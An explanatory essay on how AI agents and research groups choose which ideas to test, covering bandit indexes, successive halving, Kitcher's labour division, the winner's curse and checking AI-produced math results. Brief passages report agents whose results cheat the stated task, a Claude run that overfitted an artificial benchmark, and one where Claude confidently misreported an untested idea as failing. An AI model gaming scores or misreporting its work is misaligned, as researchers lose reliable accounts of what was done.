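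In the 1970s, the statistician John Gittins found the best policy for one version of this problem, in which later payoffs count for less than earlier ones. The policy gives each option an index and always tries the option with the highest one. An option's index is the fixed payment per trial that would be exactly as good as trying the option, if the searcher could switch permanently to the payment at any time. Heckman's (2021) *Gittins Index, Pandora's Box, and Miller's Model of Learning and Labor Market* treats job search as a bandit with a single option, where a worker keeps looking until an offer beats a fixed value like Weitzman's z.

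An untried option's index is higher than its average payoff because the searcher can keep the option if it does well and drop it if it does badly. Suppose an option's success rate is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and so averages 0.5. If each trial has a 10% chance of being the last, the option's index is about 0.70, so the searcher should try it even if another option is known to work 69% of the time. If each trial has only a 1% chance of being the last, the index is about 0.87. A searcher who expects to run 100 trials should therefore be more willing to try untested options than one who expects to run ten.

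Gittins's proof requires that an option doesn't change while the searcher works on others, and that trying one option gives no information about the others. The proof also counts the payoff from every trial, whereas a research group often cares only about its best result. For such a group, a failed trial wastes only the resources spent on it, which is a reason to explore more. Successive halving, which repeatedly drops the worse half of the options, is a common way to search for a single best option.

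Research also rarely has a fixed list of options, because someone can always propose another idea. In 1997, Donald Berry and colleagues analysed a bandit problem with unlimited options, each with a success rate equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. One good strategy for 10,000 trials is to drop each option at its first failure until one succeeds 100 times in a row, then use that one for the remaining trials. Finding that option takes an average of about 500 trials across 100 options, and about 2% of all 10,000 trials fail.

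With only 100 trials, the same strategy tries about 11 options and stops at one that succeeds ten times in a row. A hundred times as many trials justify trying only about nine times as many options, because the searcher also becomes more demanding about which one to keep. When trials are few, a searcher should ignore most of the options and settle for one that is good enough. This example favors broad search, since one option in ten works at least 90% of the time. If good options are rare, the searcher has to try many more.

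### A system that ranks research ideas

Recent AI systems face this problem with ideas instead of slot machines. Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *AIM*, built a system at Google that decides which research ideas deserve its limited number of experiments. It works in rounds:

1. A language model sorts all the ideas so far into groups, each representing a broad direction.
2. It ranks the groups, and the untested ideas within each group, using earlier results. It gives a ranking and not a predicted score.
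3. It chooses up to five ideas to test in parallel. For each one, it decides whether to use a promising group or a neglected one, and then a promising idea or an uncertain one within that group.
4. Separate agents write and run the code for each idea, and improve it using the scores.
5. An auditor discards results that cheat. If the code tested a different idea from the one the system chose, the auditor corrects the record so that the right idea gets the score.
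6. The system proposes new ideas and decides how many to test in the next round.

Choi and colleagues compared AIM with other research systems on ten engineering and machine learning tasks, giving each system the same language model and a budget of 60 or 300 experiments per task. On five tasks of speeding up ordinary software, AIM averaged 67.0% and the best rival, ScientistOne, averaged 65.4%. On five longer tasks, AIM averaged 55.8% and ScientistOne 50.9%.

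Each lead comes mostly from a single task. More than half of the 1.6-point lead comes from speeding up attention, a calculation in language models, and ScientistOne's results on that task varied a lot between its three runs. About two thirds of the 4.9-point lead comes from choosing training data, where a third system, AdaEvolve, beat both with 82.7% to AIM's 61.8%. AdaEvolve keeps changing its best program instead of managing a list of ideas. Choi and colleagues suspect that this task has a smooth landscape, where refining one recipe works better than comparing different ones.

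Removing the grouping and ranking lowered the score on the attention task from 90.5% to 85.9%, and replacing the flexible number of tests per round with a fixed schedule lowered it to 88.1%. These figures come from one task, so they are only a rough guide to what each part contributes.

One round of the data task shows how uncertain the rankings can be. In its best group, AIM tested the idea it ranked first, which scored 0.119, and the one it ranked fifth of six, which scored 0.377 and tied the best result so far. If AIM had tested only its top-ranked idea, it would have missed that result.

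Choi and colleagues also applied the base-rate calculation to directions instead of trials. If one direction in 20 is good, a group must try about 60 to have a 95% chance of finding a good one, and each direction may need many trials. With 300 experiments and 12 per direction, a group can try 25 directions, which gives a 72% chance of including a good one. With six per direction, it can try 50, which raises the chance to 92% if six experiments are enough to recognise a good direction.

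### Dividing a community's labour

Philosophers of science have asked the same question about research communities, where no manager assigns the work. In 1990, Philip Kitcher pointed out that a community can do badly if every member sensibly chooses the most promising method.

Suppose 100 scientists can choose between two methods, at most one of which can work. If n people work on a method, its probability of success is 0.6 × (1 − e^(−n/20)) for method 1 and 0.3 × (1 − e^(−n/20)) for method 2. Each extra person on a method therefore raises its probability of success by less than the previous person did.

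| How the scientists choose | On method 1 | On method 2 | Chance that either method succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the more promising method | 100 | 0 | 60% |
| Each seeks the best personal chance of winning a prize | 72 | 28 | 81% |
| A planner maximises the community's chance | 57 | 43 | 83% |

Kitcher argued that ambition can help divide scientific effort well. A scientist who wants the prize has a better chance of winning it with a less crowded method, so self-interest spreads scientists across methods almost as well as a planner would. In 2003, Michael Strevens used this kind of model to explain why nearly all the credit for a discovery goes to whoever makes it first. He argued that this rule divides labour especially well when a second discovery of the same thing adds little.

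Spreading out matters much less when there are few scientists. With 20 people, the best split puts 17 on method 1 and 3 on method 2, which gives a 38.5% chance of success, compared with 37.9% if everyone chooses method 1. A laboratory with thousands of AI agents is more like the larger community, and it can assign agents to methods directly instead of relying on ambition to spread them out.

In 2010, Kevin Zollman, whose earlier work on communication favoured less connected communities, used the history of stomach ulcers as an example of researchers giving up on an idea too early. They largely abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers after a large study in the 1950s failed to find any, and didn't return to it for decades. In Zollman's model, a community can avoid this mistake if its members share fewer results or start with strong opinions. But if they do both, they may never agree,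 even when the evidence is clear. The model therefore favours disagreement that lasts long enough to test the alternatives but eventually ends.

Later work has cast doubt on how well these results apply to real science. Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg (2011) simulated versions of Kitcher's and Strevens's models in which scientists don't know exactly what others are doing or how likely each method is to succeed. The original results didn't hold, and in some conditions they reversed. Weisberg and Muldoon had earlier used a simulated landscape to argue that communities benefit from mavericks, who avoid approaches others have tried. J. McKenzie Alexander and colleagues (2015) found errors in that work and argued that seeking novelty need not be the best strategy. Similarly, sharing fewer results helps only when learning is hard.

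### How accurate do the estimates have to be?

All these approaches justify more exploration when trials get cheaper, but they depend on information that someone has to judge or learn from trials. Weitzman's rule requires the probability and size of each payoff, the planner in Kitcher's model has to know how each method responds to extra people, and Gittins's index requires a prior for each option.

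When trials take less effort, some errors of judgement matter less. In the example with boxes A and B, the searcher should try A first if its chance of success is above about 11%. If A takes 1 unit of effort instead of 5, that threshold falls to about 2%. The searcher still has to judge whether A's chance is above the threshold, but a rough guess is more likely to be good enough.

Finding out which of two research directions succeeds more often can take far more trials than getting one success. Suppose 3% of trials succeed in one direction and 6% in the other. Detecting that difference at the 5% significance level with 80% probability takes about 750 trials of each. Those 1,500 trials would cost $7,500 at $5 each, or $15 million at $10,000 each. Running 99 trials of the worse direction gives a 95% chance of at least one success. The comparison is therefore worth paying for if a group plans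 to run 100,000 trials, but not if it needs only one success.

Misjudging a method does less harm in Kitcher's example. If the planner thinks method 2 is only a sixth as promising as it really is, the split that looks best is 75 to 25, and the true chance of success falls only from 83% to 80%. But if the planner believes method 2 can't work and assigns nobody to it, the chance falls to 60%.

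## Does quick testing discard ideas that need long work?

A group that rules out a direction before testing it never learns whether it works. Successive halving avoids this by testing every direction briefly, dropping the weakest and giving the rest more computing. One common version keeps the best third each round and triples the computing for each remaining direction. Suppose a laboratory has 27 directions, and a full test of one takes 27 units of computing.

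| Round | Directions | Units for each | Units in the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 1 | 27 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 27 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 4 | 1 | 27 | 27 |

The search takes 108 units, while testing every direction fully would take 729. If the laboratory can pause a run and resume it later, the search takes 81.

The saving depends on early scores predicting later ones. Suppose 24 of the 27 directions score between 15 and 35 after one unit and between 40 and 50 from then on, and the other three score as follows.

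| Direction | After 1 unit | After 3 | After 9 | After 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 56 | 60 | 62 |
| B | 40 | 52 | 63 | 70 |
| C | 10 | 15 | 30 | 85 |

C is last after one unit, so the laboratory drops it in the first round. It ends up with B and never learns that C would have reached 85. To win, a direction has to be in the top nine after one unit, the top three after three units and first after nine. The last round runs only the winner to completion, so the laboratory never compares two directions at full length.

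Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, worked out when a short test is safe. Suppose every score after t units lies within γ(t) of its final value. If the final scores of two directions differ by more than 2γ(t), their scores after t units are in the right order. In the example, C's first score is 75 points too low, so γ(1) is at least 75 and only a gap of more than 150 points would be safe. Nobody knows in advance how fast γ shrinks, so no finite test can prove that a dropped direction wasn't the best. The method typically matched the accuracy of standard methods about ten times as fast.

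### Insurance against slow starters

Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), in *Hyperband*, proposed running successive halving several times, with a longer first test and fewer directions each time. With a maximum of 27 units per direction, Hyperband runs four groups:

| Directions at the start | Units in the first test | Units for the group |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 1 | 108 |
| 12 | 3 | 99 |
| 6 | 9 | 108 |
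| 4 | 27 | 108 |

The last group tests every direction fully, so it would recognise C. But if each group draws its directions at random from the same 27, that group has only a 15% chance of including C. The four groups take 423 units, which is enough to test 15 random directions fully, with a 56% chance of including C. Hyperband therefore gives only weak protection against discarding slow starters, but it keeps most of the speed of successive halving when early scores are reliable.

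Early scores were reliable in many of the tests by Li and colleagues. When they tuned image-recognition networks on three datasets, Hyperband was over 20 times as fast as random search. Repeating only Hyperband's group with the shortest first tests did even better on two datasets and nearly tied for first on the third. However, the candidates were different settings of one network, such as its learning rate, and the time they take to succeed probably varies less than it does for research directions.

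### How often early rankings change

Results from machine learning are mixed. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) measured how standard classification methods improve with more training examples. They then ran successive halving on two sets of five methods. This search drops the weaker methods after a short test and retests the rest with more data. In one set, the methods rarely overtook one another as the data grew, and the search almost always picked the best or second best. In the other set, methods often overtook one another. When the first test there used only 16 examples, the search missed both of the top two about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for picking at random. Starting with 59 examples gave better results.

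Yan and colleagues chose the two sets because they contrasted, so 80% isn't a typical failure rate. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) reviews a comparison in which learning curves crossed in 15 of 36 cases. It also cites papers that found no crossing, though some of their datasets may have been too small to show it.

By contrast, very short tests worked well in Egele, Mohr and colleagues (2024), *The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch*. They gave each of 200 simple neural networks one pass through the training data, then trained the best three for up to 100 passes. This took about 500 passes, instead of the 20,000 needed to train every network for 100, and often lost little or no accuracy. Some of the networks that were best after 100 passes were also among the best after one. Discarding a network that improves slowly at first does no harm if one that improves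 quickly ends up equally good.

Quick testing does serious harm only when the best direction is both slow to show results and much better than the fast ones. According to *Meta-Learning from Learning Curves for Budget-Limited Algorithm Selection* (2024), early leaders tend to stay near the top on datasets where learning curves rarely cross, but nobody can know beforehand which datasets those are.

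Some errors are predictable, however. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and Liao, 2018) found that tuning on short runs, even runs of 100 steps, picks learning rates that are too small by several powers of ten. Small learning rates improve the score at once by reducing the random jitter in training, but they slow later progress. More trials of the same length would repeat this error.

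### Ideas that need a larger model

Laboratories also save computing by testing ideas on small models. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, compared ten model designs and found that the best design can change with model size. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), a model with 35 million parameters learned more from seeing its training data 36 times than 24 times, but at 80 million parameters 24 repetitions were better, by a margin equivalent to giving the correct next piece of text about 15% more probability.

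Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, is a well-known example of an idea that fails on small models but works on large ones. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google found that it helped models with around 100 billion parameters but often made smaller ones less accurate. A search that scored ideas only on small models would have dropped it. Wen and colleagues report that their agents' directions involving reinforcement learning, or learning from examples in the prompt, mostly failed on small models. They think these directions might work on larger models but didn't test them there.

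Poor tuning may explain many of the misleading results from small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried many training settings on models of different sizes. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. For a 95% chance of finding a good setting, a researcher therefore needs about 37 tries on the small model and ten on the larger one. With only four or 16 settings per size, the team couldn't see the usual smooth relationship between model size and performance, but with 256 they could estimate it accurately. They then compared two placements of a component called normalisation, a choice that had taken the field years to settle, and found that the placement most large models now use gets better as models grow.

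An idea that gets only one quick run on a small model may therefore fail because of its settings. Cheap trials can help if a laboratory uses them to tune each idea. The smallest models trained in under an hour on one GPU, so 256 runs would cost at most $512 per idea at $2 per GPU-hour. But Lourie and colleagues used models of at most 268 million parameters, and they warn that small errors compound in predictions for much larger models.

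Testing every idea with the same settings can also be unfair. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) ranked 23 mixtures of training data on a small model and on one eight times as large, which they tuned separately for each mixture. The two rankings disagreed badly when the small model used a standard learning rate, but their correlation rose above 0.95 when it used a tiny one. Each mixture has its own best learning rate, so any fixed rate favors some mixtures, but a tiny rate seems to reduce that advantage.

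Such fixes still need checking at full size. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites a team that accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs that used a thousandth of the compute. It also points out that small experiments alone can't establish whether their results hold at larger scale. A laboratory has to run some large experiments to find out, ideally testing a few ideas that did badly on small models.

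### Neural networks and messenger RNA

Two famous ideas did poorly for decades because something they needed was missing.

In 1958, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, a simple neural network that learned to sort its inputs into classes. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that networks with only one trainable layer can't learn some simple patterns, and interest in neural networks declined. A 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a way to train networks with several layers. In 1989, Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs trained a network of about 10,000 parameters to read handwritten digits, using about 7,300 images and three days of computing.

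Many researchers still preferred other methods in the 1990s and 2000s, because these often did as well on the small datasets of the time and were easier to train. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton trained a network of 60 million parameters on 1.2 million images, using two graphics cards for five to six days. In that year's ImageNet competition, the correct label was missing from the network's five best guesses for 15.3% of images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Better training techniques helped, but the network also needed data and computing power that nobody had in 1989, so more patience then couldn't have produced this result.

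Messenger RNA (mRNA) carries instructions from a cell's genes to the machinery that makes proteins. In 1990, Jon Wolff and colleagues injected mRNA into the muscles of mice, and the muscles made the protein it coded for. Katalin Karikó, a biochemist at the University of Pennsylvania, spent the 1990s trying to turn mRNA into treatments. She repeatedly failed to win grants, and the university demoted her in 1995.

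Synthetic mRNA provoked inflammation. Karikó and the immunologist Drew Weissman noticed that some natural kinds of RNA didn't, and that these contained chemically modified building blocks. In 2005, they reported that replacing one building block, uridine, with a modified form such as pseudouridine largely prevented the reaction. Treatments also needed tiny droplets of fat to carry the mRNA into cells. Two COVID-19 vaccines that used modified mRNA prevented about 95% of cases in trials, and regulators authorised them in December 2020. A vaccine from the German company CureVac, which used unmodified mRNA, prevented only about 48%. CureVac used a lower dose and its trial faced newer variants, so the modification may explain only part of the difference.

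Researchers in the 1990s could have guessed that neural networks might need more data and faster computers, but nobody could have guessed that synthetic mRNA needed pseudouridine until someone worked out why the mRNA failed.

### The ideas that stayed dead

We know these stories because the ideas eventually worked, but persistence has also failed many times. The Cyc project began in 1984 to give computers common sense by having people enter facts by hand. Decades of work did not produce the general intelligence its founder, Douglas Lenat, had hoped for. In 1989, two chemists claimed to have achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature. Google later paid about 30 researchers to look again, and in 2019 they reported that they had found no evidence of it.

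To learn whether it is worth working longer on ideas, we would have to count all the abandoned ones, including those that would have failed however long people worked on them. Nobody has such a count, and it would be hard to make because many people drop ideas without publishing anything.

In the example of the 27 directions, testing all of them fully takes 621 more units than successive halving. If one batch of 27 in ten contains a slow starter like C, the laboratory uses 6,210 extra units for each one it finds. Those units would be enough to run successive halving on 57 more batches, or 1,539 new directions. Full testing is the better choice only if C is worth more than the best of those 1,539, or if the laboratory has run out of new directions to try. C is more likely to be worth that much when the value of ideas has a heavy tail, and the laboratory is more likely to run out when agents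 keep proposing the same few ideas.

### Paying for patience

People also drop slow ideas because employers and funders reward quick results. In 2011, the economist Gustavo Manso modelled how to pay someone to explore. In his model, a worker can use a known method or try a new one that is probably worse but might be much better.

Suppose the known method succeeds half the time. The new one has a 40% chance of being good, in which case it succeeds 90% of the time, and otherwise it succeeds 10% of the time. Someone who tries it once, keeps it after a success and returns to the known method after a failure has these results over two periods:

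| Plan | Expected successes in period 1 | In period 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known method twice | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Try the new method first | 0.42 | 0.62 | 1.04 |

Exploring is better overall but worse in the first period, so a worker paid mainly for early success will use the known method. Paying for success in the second period leads the worker to explore. Manso concluded that the best contract for exploration tolerates and sometimes rewards early failure, pays well for long-term success, and gives the worker job security and prompt feedback. Florian Ederer and Manso later tested the idea with people running a simulated lemonade stand. Participants paid only for results in the second half explored more and found better strategies than those paid for results throughout.

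Also in 2011, Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Manso compared two ways of funding biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funds people for five years at a time, lets them change direction, tolerates early failure and winds down funding gradually if it doesn't renew. Standard grants from the US National Institutes of Health last three to five years, pay for a specific project and are harder to renew after failure. The institute's scientists published 39% more papers than similarly accomplished scientists on standard grants, and 96% more papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations. They also moved into new topics more often and published more papers that were cited less than any of their earlier ones, as we would expect if they were taking more risks.

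The institute didn't choose its scientists at random, so some of the gap may reflect its skill at spotting people about to do well. It also gave them more money and prestige, so the study can't show how much the longer horizon alone mattered.

### Papers that wait for decades

Scientific papers sometimes go almost unnoticed for decades before others begin to cite them. Qing Ke and colleagues (2015) measured this in more than 22 million papers. They drew a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to those in its peak year, then added up how far the paper fell below the line:

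B = Σ [(c_m − c_0)t/m + c_0 − c_t] / max(1, c_t),

where c_t is the number of citations in year t, m is the peak year, and the sum runs from year 0 to year m. A paper with no citations until it suddenly gets 100 in year 50 has a B of 2,450. One whose citations rise steadily to 100 has a B of 0. Ke and colleagues found no clear boundary between these "sleeping beauties" and ordinary papers. One of their examples is the 1935 paper on quantum mechanics by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, which drew relatively few citations until the 1990s.

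This count also leaves out neglected papers that were never rediscovered. But keeping a published idea available costs almost nothing compared with funding a laboratory to pursue it for 50 years. Others can return to the idea much later if someone has recorded it well enough.

### AI agents and slow ideas

Agents could make the problem worse, because their loops depend on scores from short runs, such as Karpathy's five-minute trials. A loop that keeps only improvements drops C every time, even if a thousand agents run it with the same time limit. Longer runs can also fail to help when the score is misleading. And agents sometimes give up even when they have time to continue, as the test on two unpublished AI papers showed.

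Agents also make some kinds of persistence much cheaper. At $4 an hour, one agent could work on an unpopular idea without a break for a year for about $35,000 in model calls, without putting a researcher's career at risk. It can also read its training logs and repair a method that a search guided only by scores would abandon. But agents save labour, which matters little when each test is a large training run.

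Agents can also record every failure, including the settings they tried. Wen and colleagues suggest using these logs to train later agents and to save other researchers from repeating the same failures. A laboratory could also use the logs to retest old ideas when a larger model or dataset arrives. Repeating the first round for all 26 rejected directions would take 26 units, about a quarter of the original search. Retesting could rescue an idea held back by a lack of data or computing, as neural networks were, but it wouldn't have helped mRNA, because repeating the old experiment would have produced the same inflammation.

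No published study appears to have measured whether agents drop slow ideas more often than people do. A laboratory could test this by giving agents and people the same problem, with a hidden solution that scores badly in short runs and best in long ones. The problem would have to be new, because agents may know from their training which old slow ideas succeeded.

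## Does choosing among results need taste too?

No matter how long a group runs its trials, it ends up with a list of scores, and someone has to decide which to act on. That person has to judge whether a result is real, whether the score measures what matters, whether the result will hold elsewhere, and whether it is worth having. These judgements fall outside the strict definition of research taste, but if they require the same knowledge and skill, parallel exploration has only moved the need for taste to a later stage.

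### Is the result real?

Suppose 1,000 agents each make a change to a system that has no effect, and every version takes a 100-question test. Each version has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, so luck gives the scores a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is about 3.24 standard deviations above average, so the best version scores about 66%. Someone who saw only that version would calculate that luck had less than a one in 1,000 chance of producing such a score, but the version would average 50% on new questions.

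The winner's curse also applies when the ideas do differ. This table assumes that their true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point.

| Ideas tested | Questions per idea | Winner's measured lead over the average idea | Winner's real lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 16.5 points | 0.6 points |
| 10,000 | 100 | 19.6 points | 0.8 points |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 6.1 points | 1.7 points |

The options in the last two rows cost the same. Using ten times as many ideas improves the real result by about a fifth, while using ten times as many questions nearly triples it. Shrinking the winner's estimate, as megastudies do, corrects its estimated lead but doesn't help pick a better winner.

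A test of statistical significance doesn't solve the problem when few ideas work. Suppose 3% of 1,000 ideas work, and the test detects 80% of those but also passes 5% of the rest by luck. It then passes 24 ideas that work and about 49 that don't, so two thirds of the apparent successes are false.

Gideoni and colleagues found this problem in searches for agent designs. Each design was a program that made up to ten calls to a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, to answer a question from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. They compared random sampling with ShinkaEvolve and ADAS, an earlier system for designing agents. Each search scored about 50 to 90 designs on the 30 questions from 2024, asking each question three times, and kept the best. They then tested the winners on the 2025 questions.

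The winners' accuracy fell by more than 10% on the new questions. The researchers compared them with a majority vote, which takes the model's most common answer over five or ten attempts at the same question. The vote's accuracy also fell, by only about 5%, probably because the 2025 questions were harder, but it beat every design the searches had found.

Luck can explain much of the difference. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that they would have to ask each question more than 60 times to get the standard deviation down to 0.5 points. Asking three times therefore leaves a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, so the best of 50 equally good designs would look about 5 points better than it is. When they retested the winners with ten attempts per question, the scores on the 2024 questions fell too. ShinkaEvolve and random sampling turned out equally good.

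To fix this, they give every design a short test and then retest the top fifth with more questions, which costs about half as much as giving every design the long test. They recommend basing final results on at least 300 question attempts. They also compare designs by how often one run of a design would beat one run of each rival. If one design always scores 20%, and another scores 12% nine times in ten and 100% otherwise, the second has the higher average (20.8%) but loses nine times in ten.

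With these changes, random sampling found a better design than any earlier search had. That design did about as well as a majority vote of ten, which needs no search. The test covered only one small model and one kind of question, but the changes require no special insight into agent design. Of the four judgements, deciding whether a result is real is the easiest to replace with more trials, as long as the extra trials retest the same ideas instead of adding new ones.

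### Does the score measure what matters?

Checking a formal proof has no such noise, because Lean accepts or rejects a given proof the same way every time. But Lean checks the proof only against the statement someone wrote, which may not match the question people meant to ask.

In December 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities ran an agent called Aletheia on 700 problems that Bloom's catalogue of Erdős problems listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, give these counts:

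| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that passed an AI checker | 212 |
| Answers that people could clearly grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question that Erdős meant | 13 |
| Apparently new answers | 5 |

Fifty of the 63 correct answers solved a problem that nobody had meant to pose. Often, Aletheia chose a valid definition of a technical term but not the intended one. In other cases, the website or Erdős had left out a condition, which made the problem too easy. The version of problem 75 that Aletheia solved wasn't trivial, and the team learned only from outside experts that Erdős's own wording was flawed.

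If someone had translated Aletheia's reading of each problem into Lean, all 63 answers could have passed formal verification, which also can't detect that a solution already exists. The team spent longer searching the literature and working out what Erdős meant than on any other step, and its count of new solutions fell from nine to five during that work. Google DeepMind (2026) later counted four.

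*From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that eight of the 13 had earlier solutions in the literature and that some of the 700 problems weren't really open, so we shouldn't read 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs. But the counts do show how much judging was needed. Even after an AI checker had removed 488 answers, people graded 200 to find five new ones, or 40 for each new one. The checker made the project possible for a small team, though more than two thirds of the answers it passed were wrong. The team graded only the answers it passed, so we can't tell how many correct ones it rejected.

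### The cost of checking 722 manuscripts

OpenAI went much further in October 2026, when it published 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of related results. They came from an unreleased model that it had given about 4,000 open problems. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, these were the results the company considered significant enough to publish.

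The average result took ChatGPT Pro about three hours of computing. At that rate, producing one result for each of the 372 groups, one after another, would take 47 days, not counting time spent on problems it failed to solve. If an expert needs a week to check each group, checking them all would take one person more than seven years.

The checking soon found mistakes. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the results without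 a Lean proof.

A Lean proof doesn't remove the need for readers. In September, OpenAI published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, along with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. If so, mathematicians who study the paper are reading an argument that no machine has checked.

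Lean can't check whether a result properly credits earlier work either. OpenAI had also published ten results from a version of Astra in the summer, with Lean proofs. Scientific American reported that, according to experts, two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

### Will the result hold elsewhere?

Researchers often score results on a stand-in for the real problem because the real one is slow or expensive to test. One researcher describes such a case in *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to break a language model's internal activity into separate features that people can interpret. Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so the researcher had helped build an artificial one with about 16,000 known features.

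Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem in a loop, with occasional hints. It raised the F1 score, which measures how accurately an SAE detects the features, from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and to 0.97 within another day. The researcher hadn't thought that score possible. Claude got part of the gain by adapting an algorithm from a 2010 paper that the researcher had never heard of.

The researcher hasn't been able to show that the improvements work on real language models. The adapted algorithm seems to fail on them with the setting that worked best on the artificial model, and with milder settings any gain is hard to distinguish from noise. The researcher suspects that Claude tuned its method too closely to one artificial model, and plans to build a varied set of artificial models.

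The cost of testing makes this gap hard to close. A trial on the artificial model takes about 20 minutes on one GPU, or about $0.67 at $2 per GPU-hour. Testing one change properly on real models can cost more than $1,000, as much as 1,500 cheap trials. So someone has to judge which improvements deserve the expensive test, just as they would have to choose among ideas if every trial were expensive. The method from Anthropic's April study also looked good on small models, but it brought no significant gain in Claude Sonnet 4.

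Agents can also misreport their own results. In one trial, a bug kept Claude's code from testing the idea, but Claude confidently reported that the idea didn't work. The researcher caught the mistake, but a search that runs thousands of trials could discard many good ideas this way without anyone noticing.

### Is the result worth having?

A result can be real, answer the right question and hold elsewhere, yet still be unimportant. Feng and colleagues' experts thought none of the five new Erdős solutions deserved its own research paper, and that some were at the level of graduate exercises. One of the rediscovered solutions had appeared as an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seemed unaware that they had solved an Erdős problem. The team suspects that people had found the other solutions too, but never published them because they seemed unimportant.

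One way to improve the odds is to take questions from people who want the answers. *Bolzano* (2026) describes a system that extracts open questions from research papers and tries to answer them. In 3,800 attempts, it found a few hundred solutions. Its developers sent these to the papers' authors, some of whom plan to add them to revised versions. Four of the confirmed solutions answered questions from papers accepted at a leading conference in theoretical computer science. The papers' authors supply much of the taste by choosing the questions, and they also judge the answers.

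OpenAI's release may show what happens when results are chosen without taste. According to Infobae, several mathematicians found some of the questions so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them, and suggested that the model might be generating its own problems. OpenAI didn't respond to questions about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model might be good at finding questions that people overlook, or it might be selecting questions that it can answer. Mathematicians can tell which only by deciding whether they care about the results.

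### How far can a machine judge?

The share of the judging that a program can do varies by field. In this table, it falls from top to bottom.

| Field | What a machine can judge | What people still judge |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Whether every step follows | Whether the statement is the intended one, and whether the result is new and interesting |
| Program speed | Running time, and whether the output passes the tests | Whether the tests cover real use |
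| Model training | Benchmark scores, with some noise | Whether the benchmark reflects real use and the gain survives in larger models |
| Biology | Predicted properties, and with laboratory robots, effects on cells | Whether the effect will carry over to patients |
| Conceptual work | Whether a text covers the set points and is consistent | Almost everything else |

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company repeats with every new model, in which Claude has to make code that trains a small AI model run faster while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about three times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach four times. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends on how inefficient the original code was, so it doesn't mean that real training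 would run 52 times as fast. The test measures speed on this code almost perfectly, but deciding how much that speed is worth takes a separate judgement.

In biology, even with a perfect program, experiments can go only as fast as cells grow. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a team at Imperial College London that spent most of a decade working out how some superbugs spread resistance to antibiotics. When the team described the problem to Google's AI system Co-Scientist, it returned five explanations in two days and ranked the team's unpublished one first. But the team knew it was correct only because they had already done the experiments.

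A small test at Stanford University suggests that a program can also choose what to test. Gary Peltz, a researcher there, used his expertise to pick two existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, and Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist picked three. Two of Co-Scientist's drugs helped in human liver cells, and neither of Peltz's did. However, the test covered only five drugs, Google DeepMind is reporting on its own product, and patients may respond differently from cells.

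For conceptual work, such as deciding what it would mean for an AI system to be honest, people disagree about how to score results. When experts can't agree on which research questions are good, as happened in the study of political science proposals, a program trained to match their ratings would learn their disagreements as well. Li (2026) warns in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* of a related mistake that can happen in any field. A proof checker or benchmark shows only that a candidate meets the stated conditions, but researchers often claim something broader.

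### Can people design an evaluator once and reuse it?

One view is that people can put their judgement into the evaluator instead of into each idea. If an expert spends 200 hours designing an evaluator and a group uses it for 10,000 trials, that is 72 seconds of expert time per trial. Spending 15 minutes judging each of 10,000 ideas would take 2,500 hours. Anthropic reuses its speed test in this way. Anthropic also argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. Even if Claude never acquires good taste, each researcher could then direct far more work.

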